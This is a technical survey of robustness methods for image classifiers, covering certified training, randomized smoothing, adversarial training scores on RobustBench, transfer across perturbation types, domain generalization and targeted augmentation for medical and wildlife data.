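The public leaderboard RobustBench includes one model, published in 2020, that was trained using interval bounds. It correctly classifies 44.73% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. At a limit of 8/255, its developers can prove that it is right on 32.24% of the test images, and it is right on 32.64% under the leaderboard's attack. No proof could certify more than 32.64%, so the low certified figure is due almost entirely to the model rather than the proof. An undefended network, also on the leaderboard,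 gets 94.78% of the unaltered images right, though it is much larger. The 2020 model is too old to show what certified training can achieve now.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for interval bounds. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed answer cannot change for any perturbation whose L2 size is below

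R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the worst case, all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up, and the radius becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, this gives R = 0.32. With p_A = 0.99, it gives 0.58.

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the certificate has to rely on samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the 3/n rule puts p_A above 0.997 with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.69. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.00, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by less than 50%. Even with 1,000 copies, a car that handles 10 camera frames a second would have to run its classifier 10,000 times a second.

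More noise would also enlarge the radius, but only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy images, so engineers usually train it on such images. But strong noise may completely hide a tumour that is only a few pixels wide.

These radii are small in practice. A radius of 0.5 covers changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. A typical 224 × 224 input from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, has 49 times as many values, so the same radius covers changing each one by a third of a level. A 10 × 10 pixel sticker that changes each colour value by half the full range has an L2 size of 8.7, far larger than the certified radius.

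Both kinds of certificate cover only stability, and a wrong answer can be stable too. Testers therefore count an image towards certified accuracy only if the answer is both certified and correct. They can check correctness because the test set is labelled, but a driver or doctor using the system has no label to check the answer against.

### Augmentation

General-purpose augmentation is the simplest of these techniques. During training, software randomly crops, flips, blurs or recolours the images, adds noise to them, or blends two of them. The model learns to give the right answer on average across these changes. Ben Braiek and Khomh class this as a data-centric method because it changes the data rather than the model. It adds little computation to training.

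Augmentation gives no guarantee, because random changes rarely include the worst case. If each input in the three-input example changes by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, only about one change in 10,000 flips the answer, whereas an attacker who chooses the changes flips it every time. A model could train on thousands of random changes without any of them flipping the answer. Augmentation makes more sense against rain or sensor noise, because nobody chooses those changes to do as much damage as possible.

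Even data augmentation requires some knowledge of the task. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring reverses the meaning of a "turn left" sign. Flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, as in a rare medical condition. An engineer who applies standard augmentations without checking them could teach the model to ignore something important.

### Current scores

RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It ranks them by robust accuracy, using a lower figure than the AutoAttack score if another attack has found more errors. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network scores 0% when attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The model from the 2018 paper that established adversarial training with projected gradient descent scores 44.04% under the same limit, and its accuracy on unmodified images is 87.14%.

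Scores have risen considerably since then. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. For ImageNet, the table's reference point is a transformer from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

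| Test set | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu, Song and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu, Song and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu, Song and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 71.54% on ImageNet, again under AutoAttack. If the perturbation limits match, that is an improvement of only half a point in a year. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not directly comparable, since the usual perturbation limit on ImageNet is half as large.

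These are large gains over 2018, but still far from what a safety engineer would want. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 3% of its range can make the best CIFAR-10 model in the table misclassify a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, the attacker succeeds on more than half.

Some published gains also disappear under closer testing. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a network after training, appeared to raise the score of the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack then lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without the add-on. A second network's score appeared to rise from 71.07% to 72.08%, then fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack. This attack works around the add-on's effect on gradients, which can make standard attacks less effective. Measuring robustness correctly on this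 generic benchmark therefore required an attack designed for one particular defence.

MeanSparse models also have slightly higher robust accuracies than the table shows on two of the tests: 87.28% for CIFAR-10 under L2 and 44.78% for CIFAR-100. Given these corrections, treating the table's scores as records would be unwise.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, which hides how much the defence reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of undefended models. Measured against the best undefended model, the average loss was 12.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.9 on ImageNet and 29.5 on CIFAR-100.

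Part of this loss arises because the best undefended models often have better architectures or more data, not because of robustness. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture. The average losses fell to 7.6, 8.5 and 17.5 points. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss was 14.0 points, but this figure comes from only ten models. No robust model beat its undefended match by more than 0.4 points.

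Bunzel's attempt to control for extra data is less successful. On ImageNet, the best undefended model "without extra data" has the same 91.0% accuracy as the best model overall, CoCa, which was trained on billions of additional images. The "without extra data" label, which comes from the public leaderboard that supplied the data, appears to be wrong. The comparison by architecture is more useful, although it also depends on the choice of baseline.

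The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on which undefended network is the baseline. For example, RobustBench lists an adversarially trained version of WideResNet-28-10, a widely used network, with a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 percentage points below Bunzel's undefended reference for this architecture (96.0%), but 2.3 points below the undefended version on RobustBench (94.78%). The robust version also trained on 20 million generated images, which might have helped an undefended network too, so the fairest baseline would be an undefended network trained with the same extra images.

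Optimists about adversarial training reply that more data, larger models and better objectives have made the loss much smaller. Bunzel's figures partly support them. On ImageNet, the average robust model trailed the best undefended model of its time by 25.0 points in 2019 and 13.7 points in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period, although it had been as low as 6.3 in 2023.

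The leading models have narrowed the accuracy gap further. The models in the table above trail the same best undefended scores by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, 13.6 on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on ImageNet. The 2018 CIFAR-10 model trails by 12.4 points, so about 70% of that gap has closed. The remaining 3.7 points are still significant because the undefended model misclassifies only 0.5% of ordinary images, while the robust model misclassifies 4.2%, more than eight times as many. For a system that rarely faces attackers, those extra errors could easily outweigh the protection.

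Wu, Song and colleagues measured how generated training images, a larger model and longer training affect accuracy. A transformer trained only on CIFAR-10's own images had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9%. Training on a mix of 90% generated images and 10% originals raised these to 94.4% and 73.8%. These robust accuracies are probably slightly too high, because they come from an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack. In separate tests, a larger model added 0.9 points of robust accuracy, and three times as much training added 1.2. Combining the larger model with five times as much training added 3.7. Clean accuracy rose in every case.

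Changes to the objective have had smaller effects. In TRADES, a common version of adversarial training, the objective is the loss on the clean input plus β times the largest change in the model's output that the attack can find. A higher β puts more weight on stability. In the transformer tests, lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.2%. A team that copied the higher setting from work on another architecture would have lost clean accuracy without gaining robustness.

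*Generalist++* (2025) separates the aims of clean and robust accuracy more thoroughly, by training different copies of a network on clean and attacked inputs and then combining their weights. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, this raised clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy by 0.92 points at 4/255. An undefended ResNet-50 gets about 76%, so the method recovered roughly an eighth of the lost clean accuracy.

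The gains from generated data are in some doubt. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that large generated datasets contain images very similar to those in the test set, and more similar than the original training images are. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches in the generated data. Training on only the most similar 1% or so of the generated images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them. A manufacturer whose cameras record scenes unlike any benchmark should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the leaderboard suggests. Testing on images collected after the data was generated would show how much smaller the improvement is.

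### The cost of computing

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every example must be attacked before the model trains on it. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training step require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Large generated datasets increase the total further. Training their best CIFAR-10 model took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though each image is only 32 × 32 pixels. The longest run by Wu, Song and colleagues would take about 43 hours at their reported speed on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's specialised chips, assuming the usual 50,000 images per pass.

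Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far more computing could go. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations with 2024 methods. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and a better training method could change it. The same fit did have an immediate use, since it showed that earlier teams had divided their computing poorly between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less.

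The 90% ceiling may be a fault in the test. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. A model can be right to change its answer for such images, and it could score 100% only by giving them labels that no longer fit.

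Adversarial training can be approximated with less computation. *Generalist++* used three attack steps on ImageNet instead of ten. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues, 2024) replaced the attack with a penalty for being too sensitive to inputs. In the linear example, this amounts to penalising the size of the weights, which determines how far an attacker can move the score. On ImageNet, the method reached a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 56% for adversarial training with a three-step attack, and used 60% of the computation. A small team might reasonably accept the lower accuracy in return for that saving.

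### The relative cost of attack and defence

Meyers argues in a 2025 Umeå University thesis that attacking a model usually takes less computation than defending it. Large experiments in the thesis indicate that an attacker can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so twice as many examples take twice as long. For some models, such as certain support vector machines, training time grows faster than the dataset. If a defender repeatedly adds adversarial examples to the data and retrains such a model, the gap between the defender's computing time and the attacker's can widen with each round. Meyers concludes that this kind of retraining is not feasible for models that already take a lot of computation to train.

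The imbalance exists for neural networks too, even though each pass through their training data takes linear time. A ten-step attack on one image needs about ten gradient calculations. Using the same attack to train on 300 million images needs about three billion, and a developer who changes the network has to repeat the training. Meyers also reports that developers can reduce the cost by using cheap, low-precision hardware, which improved robustness without reducing accuracy in the thesis's tests.

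Several teams have trained large robust models, so "not feasible" is too strong in general. A developer trains a model once and can use it in every device it sells, while an attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each input, unless one perturbation works on many. The ratio of training cost to attack cost also omits what an attack would achieve. Someone who wants to fool an insulin pump may need only a second of computing, but may also need access to the sensor's signal. Securing that signal could cost the manufacturer much less than retraining the model.

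## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Researchers have trained models on some changes and tested them on others to see whether generic methods protect against unanticipated changes. The benefit often carries over, but mainly to changes that resemble the ones in training.

### Image corruptions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of one network to sort images into 16 categories. Each copy learned from images with a single distortion and outperformed people on that distortion. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

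Training on a variety of distortions did not make a network robust to a new one. A network trained on eight distortions did well on all eight, but its accuracy was only 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of its training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Noise training is more promising as a generic method than this result suggested. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that properly tuned training with two simple kinds of noise carried over surprisingly well to unseen corruptions. It easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 synthetic corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

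Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation for such mixed results: training helps with a corruption if some of the training images look similar to it. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations, such as shifting an image or altering its colours. For each combination, they calculated

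distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where a is a sampled augmentation, c is a sample of the corruption, and f is the average change that either one causes in a trained network's last hidden layer. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and training on such images reduced errors under motion blur even though the training included no blur.

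The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed two corruptions in training, errors on one stayed low until its share was almost zero. A broad set of augmentations can therefore protect against many corruptions, as long as it occasionally produces examples similar to each one.

A benchmark can also be misleading because researchers usually remove its own corruptions from the training images but may leave in others that look almost the same. Mintun and colleagues therefore created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that a network with standard training would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The last column below gives the share of each method's improvement over standard training that remained on the new corruptions.

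| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Improvement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix, which combines simple image changes at random, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C. However, Patch Gaussian lost most of its benefit on the new corruptions. The broader methods kept more than half of theirs, which is evidence of transfer. The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general, because robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline.

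### Changes in the real world

Synthetic corruptions are convenient for testing, but a deployed system also has to handle new places and cameras. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested several generic methods on such changes. One of their test sets contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects that the networks had learned from photographs. A standard network misclassified 63.9% of the renditions. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with altered internals, reduced this to 53.2% when combined with AugMix. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs, so gains on synthetic corruptions can carry over to natural ones.

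The same methods barely helped when networks were tested on photographs from another country. The networks learned to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The standard network's error rate was 27.2% on new photographs from those countries and 56.7% on photographs from France. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, which these augmentations do not imitate. The result was similar when the size, visibility and angle of clothing changed. A standard network's average precision fell from 77.6 to 55.1, and the best augmentation raised it only to 57.3.

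Compared with standard training, adversarial training raised the error rate on the renditions from 63.9% to 68.6%, and on ordinary photographs of the same objects from 7.9% to 25.1%. The gap between the two error rates shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, so this is another case in which a less accurate model gets a better relative score.

### Conflicts between attacks

Protection against one attack can also conflict with protection against another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this in a simple setting for L∞ and L1 attacks. An L∞ attacker can change every input a little, while an L1 attacker is limited only in the sum of the absolute changes and so can change a few inputs a lot.

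The classifier has to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It receives one strong input, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also receives d weak inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number equal to α/√d for some constant α. Each weak input gives almost no information about y, but all d of them together can give a lot.

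Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. The L∞ attacker may change every input by up to 2η, or 0.04, and the L1 attacker may make changes that total 2.

- **A classifier that uses only x₀** is right 95% of the time. The L∞ attacker cannot change the sign of x₀, but the L1 attacker can move it from 1 to −1 and make every answer wrong.
- **A classifier that adds up the weak inputs** is right about 98% of the time, because the sum averages 200 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 100. The L1 attacker can move the sum by only 2, but the L∞ attacker can move it by 400, which reduces accuracy to about 2%.

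No combination of the inputs avoids the conflict. Suppose the L1 attacker reverses x₀ when y is +1, and the L∞ attacker adds 2η to every weak input when y is −1. In both cases, x₀ is −1 with probability p₀, and the weak inputs have mean +η. The attacked inputs have the same distribution, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. The error rates under the two attacks must therefore add to at least 100%, so their average is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

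The proof assumes that there is no other evidence and that each attacker has just enough power to reverse one kind of input. If the attackers are weaker, the conflict may disappear. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the distributions in the proof are much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but a real image may well contain evidence that survives both attacks.

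Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a milder conflict and some substantial transfer. An ordinary network scored zero under either attack. Training on L∞ attacks gave a robust accuracy of 71.0% under L∞ but only about 19% under L1. Training on L1 attacks alone gave 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L∞. The choice of training attack can therefore matter a great deal to a team that expects to face both.

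### Several changes at once

A team can also train against both attacks. For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh generated an L1 and an L∞ attack and trained on the more harmful one. The resulting network withstood both attacks on 61.1% of the test images, more than either specialised network but less than the 66.2% that would have been possible if defending against one attack did not weaken the defence against the other.

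As with averages over corruptions, a model's separate scores on two changes do not determine how many images it withstands both changes on. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100 images under change A and on 30 under change B. It withstands both changes on 70 images if the same 30 fail each time, but on only 40 if no image fails under both. In general, the number is 40 plus the number of images that fail under both changes. If failures were independent, about nine images would fail under both, so the model would withstand both changes on about 49.

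Researchers call the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the *union accuracy*. *S2O* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any one change. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, the union accuracy was 61.1%, close to this limit. The network's accuracy averaged 64.1% over the two attacks, so if failures under the two attacks had been independent, the union accuracy would have been about 41%. The network classified most images correctly under both attacks or under neither, perhaps because some images are easier to classify.

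Union accuracy covers only one change at a time, but a car's camera may face fog and a dirty lens together. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against both L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. It withstood both attacks, applied separately, on 65.7% of images. When the attacker could mix the two, accuracy fell to 56.0%, even though the attacker had to weaken one part of the attack to strengthen the other. Mixing L1 and L∞ attacks did less harm, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

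Engineers could train on the expected combination of corruptions, but *Instant Video Models* (2025) points out that this requires knowing them all in advance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a way to avoid collecting examples of every combination. Engineers learn one model of how contrast varies and another of how brightness varies, then apply both to the training images. Classifiers trained this way were nearly 25% more robust to the combined change than the baselines. Someone still has to identify the two changes, so the method is only partly generic.

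Training against several norms has improved since 2019, but the scores remain low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, its method reached 39.65%, with a clean accuracy of 73.58%. Nearly half of the images that the model normally gets right are therefore misclassified under at least one attack.

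However, a team may not need to train on every norm. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work showing that training on L1 and L∞ attacks can also protect against the norms between them, such as L2. Models with certified robustness to both L1 and L∞ attacks have a mathematical guarantee of this kind.

### Recent tests of unforeseen attacks

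Recent studies mostly support the older findings, although they show more benefit from training on norm-limited attacks. For *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on L∞ attacks alone, then also tested them on L1 attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions. On two of the six datasets, the best models stayed above 80% accuracy under every type of change. Robustness transferred much better than Tramèr and Boneh found, though the datasets and perturbation limits differ.

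The same study found that models ranking highly under one type of change tended to rank highly under the others, with an average correlation of 0.795. The correlation is useful for choosing a model, but it is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because a model that is better in general will rank highly on every test, and because the average includes rankings on unaltered images.

*Auto-ART* (2026) gives a less favourable result for ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their accuracy was 12.3 points below their L∞ score when averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points below it under the worst norm. As in 2019, L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to models trained on L∞. The size of such drops depends partly on the limits the tester chooses, since there is no natural way to match an L1 limit to an L∞ one.

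Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, examined a much wider range of attacks, 21 in all, including versions of fog, snow and blur designed to cause errors. They started with a CIFAR-10 model that was already robust to L∞ attacks, trained it briefly on one attack at a time, and measured how its accuracy under the others changed. Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most of the other types, but training on most of those types tended to weaken protection against norm-limited attacks, and the total losses outweighed the total gains. Each round lasted only three passes through the data, so longer training might give a different balance.

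*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks lose substantial accuracy even when only the attack's strength changes between training and testing. The paper proposes a single network that takes the expected strength as an extra input. This network performed better when the expected strength was wrong.

Robustness also transfers unevenly outside image recognition. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), adversarial training of network intrusion detectors cut the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 25%, but the benefit varied with the type of attack. The retrained detectors also had a new category for altered attacks, which may account for some of the improvement.

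### Learning from several sources

Domain-generalization algorithms are generic methods for training a model on data from several sources, such as scans from different hospitals, so that it works on data from a new source. They look for patterns that stay the same across the training sources, in the hope that these will also hold for the new one. For example, CORAL trains a network so that its internal features have similar averages and correlations for every training source.

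Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight domain generalization algorithms with ordinary training on the pooled data. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, holding out one source at a time for testing and trying the same number of settings for every algorithm. When they chose settings using only the training sources, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 67.0%, and the best alternative, CORAL, had 67.2%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however they chose the settings. Many of the gains reported earlier probably came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline.

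Colored MNIST, a collection in which the relationship between an image and its label changes from one source to another, was a partial exception. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the hidden source, invariant risk minimization, an algorithm that looks for features with the same relationship to the label in every source, scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When they chose the settings using only the training sources, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. The algorithm's assumption may have suited the problem, but using it required information about the hidden source.

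Later comparisons have had similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which better-tuned ordinary training outperformed all the recent algorithms on the same benchmark. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) extends the comparison to models that recognise activities from phone sensors. No alternative training objective was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and several were significantly worse in one of the two main test settings.

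Ordinary training on pooled data has a provable weakness when the best answer for the same input differs between sources. Suppose a mark on a scan indicates disease in 80% of cases at one hospital and 20% at another, with equal numbers of patients. A model that ignores the hospital is right about half the time whichever answer it gives, while one that takes the hospital into account can be right 80% of the time. At a third hospital, the second model would need some information about which of the first two hospitals the new one resembles.

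## How do tailored methods work?

Tailored methods use knowledge of the task. Engineers can build this knowledge into the training data, the training objective, or the deployed system around the trained model.

### Knowledge in the training data

*Targeted augmentation* alters training examples in a way that someone has designed for the task. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, explain why it can beat generic augmentation when a model has to work at new sites, such as hospitals or wildlife cameras that supplied no training data. They sort the features of an input by whether they help to predict the label and whether they vary between sites. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the four types are:

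| | Much the same at every site | Varies between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the species | The animal itself | The habitat |
| Does not help | The direction the animal faces | The particular trees in the background |

Habitat helps a network identify the animal in a photograph, because the animal is often blurred or half hidden and habitat narrows down the possible species. African elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemalan forests. But every photograph from one camera has nearly the same background, so a network can also learn to link the particular trees there with the species that happen to walk past them, a link that does not help at a new camera.

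Generic augmentation does not break this link. Flipping a photograph changes the direction the animal faces, but the same trees are still behind it. Taking more photographs with the same cameras does not help either, because the problem is the small number of cameras.

Training on more hospitals makes an irrelevant feature less likely to match the cancer stage by chance. Suppose half of all hospitals use a dark stain on their slides and half treat mostly late-stage cancers, with no connection between the two. Among three training hospitals, there is a one in four chance that the dark stain and the late-stage cancers either always occur together or never do. A model can then use the stain to infer the stage, however many slides each hospital provides. With ten hospitals, the chance is only 1 in 512. But if slides had 500 irrelevant features like the stain, about one of them would still match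 the stage perfectly by luck.

Gao and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models. They assume unlimited examples from each of D training sites and a total of p features that vary between sites. Let C be the whole reduction in error that the useful site features, such as habitat, can provide. Compared with the best possible linear model, the expected extra error at new sites is

- at least C × (1 − D/p) with generic augmentation or none, if D is less than p
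- exactly C if augmentation randomises every feature that varies between sites
- at most roughly proportional to (log D)/D if augmentation randomises only the useless ones, once D is large enough compared with the number of useful ones.

In symbols, C = τ²γ²‖β‖²/(1 + γ²), where τ² is the variance of the site features between sites, γ² is that variance divided by the variance within a site, and β contains the weights of the useful features.

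In their simulations, 5 site features were useful, 500 were useless, and γ² was 10. With 250 sites, the bounds imply that the extra error is at least 50% of C without targeted augmentation and less than 4% of C with it. Randomising everything that varies between sites makes the extra error equal to C, however many sites there are, because the model can no longer use habitat.

Generic augmentation has no effect in this theory because it only teaches a model to ignore features such as the direction an animal faces, which the model already learns to do from unlimited data. It can help with a realistic amount of data. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total, it reduced the error, and randomising all the site features also beat training without augmentation when there were few sites.

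Gao and colleagues then designed augmentations for three real tasks. For wildlife photographs, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto an empty background from a camera that had recorded the same species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. For bird calls, they pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and imitated different microphone settings.

The third task was to detect tumours in small patches of stained tissue. Pathologists colour tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the resulting shades differ between hospitals. The augmentation, called stain colour jitter, converts a patch's colours into amounts of dye, changes the amounts at random, and converts them back to colours, leaving the shapes of the cells unchanged.

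On tumour patches from a hospital left out of training, the tailored method reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, rose from 33.3% to 36.5% on wildlife images from new cameras and from 31.8% to 37.8% on bird calls from new microphones. In all three cases, the best competing method was a generic augmentation.

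Another experiment tested whether preserving habitat matters. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7%, and mixing bird calls across regions scored 33.7%. Preserving habitat raised these scores by 1.8 and 4.1 points. The cruder versions still beat every generic method, so discarding useful site features did less harm than one might expect from the theorem. Preserving habitat also took little expertise, since matching cameras by the species they had recorded worked about as well as matching them by country (36.5% against 36.7%).

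Removing site differences fails more fundamentally when the site affects the label itself, as with the scan mark that usually meant disease at one hospital but not at another. The label then still depends on the hospital, no matter which image features the model uses.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, deal with this by giving each hospital its own shift. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, for example, the model adds the shift to a score calculated from the image:

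probability of a pneumonia diagnosis = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + shift)).

An image with a score of 1 then has a 50% probability at a hospital with a shift of −1 and an 88% probability at one with a shift of +1. For a new hospital, the model averages over the likely shifts. Slavutsky and Blei report that this approach outperformed methods that look for invariant features on a range of tasks. The approach assumes that a single number can capture a hospital's whole effect on its diagnoses.

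### Later results on the same tasks

The 2023 scores are no longer the best. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) tested whether *pretraining*, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images, could replace targeted augmentation. It could on tumour patches, where pretraining on unlabelled slides, including some from the new hospitals, gave an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 90.5% for stain jitter without pretraining. Using both gave 94.9%. On wildlife, pretraining scored only 31.2%, against 36.1% for targeted augmentation. But the wildlife network was pretrained on general photographs from ImageNet, so this result does not show how well pretraining on unlabelled images from the new cameras would work.

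Qu and Xie also give a recipe for designing a targeted augmentation:

1. Find a feature on which the training data and the new data differ.
2. Estimate how that feature is distributed in the new data.
3. Use knowledge of the task to write a transformation that gives an example a new value of the feature.
4. Sample new values and transform the training examples accordingly.

One study combined generic pretraining with a tailored augmentation to classify stars and other astronomical objects. Experts can label only the bright, nearby objects, so the augmentation uses physics to calculate how a nearby object would look from further away. Accuracy on the full range of objects was 61.3% with ordinary training, 67.8% with pretraining, 67.5% with the augmentation and 79.9% with both. The combined gain of 18.6 points is larger than the sum of the two separate gains, 12.7 points, so each technique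 made the other more useful.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *D-GAP* to provide the benefits of targeted augmentation without an expert. The method breaks an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. Changing the strengths of the waves mostly changes colour and texture, while their positions carry most of the shapes. D-GAP mixes in wave strengths from an image of the new site, most heavily at the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. It then blends in some of the other image's pixels to restore detail.

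| Method | Tumour patches | Wildlife | Bird calls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2% | 30.2% | 27.8% | Gao and colleagues |
| Best generic augmentation | 75.3% | 33.3% | 31.8% | Gao and colleagues |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5% | 36.5% | 37.8% | Gao and colleagues |
| Pretraining and targeted augmentation | 94.9% | 36.9% | – | Qu and Xie |
| D-GAP | 96.4% | 36.8% | 40.7% | Wang and colleagues |
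| CLIP, no augmentation | 96.0% | 43.5% | – | Gao and colleagues |
| CLIP, targeted augmentation | 97.1% | 45.5% | – | Gao and colleagues |

D-GAP beats the hand-designed augmentation on tumours and matches it on wildlife. But it needs unlabelled images from the new site, so it cannot prepare a model for a hospital that has not yet supplied any slides, whereas stain jitter can. Each training step with D-GAP also takes 3.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

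Switching to CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text from the internet, improved tumour detection far more than adding stain jitter to CLIP did. This suggests that a strong generic starting point can replace much of the tailoring. Stain jitter still cut CLIP's error rate by more than a quarter, from 4.0% to 2.9%, with very little extra computing.

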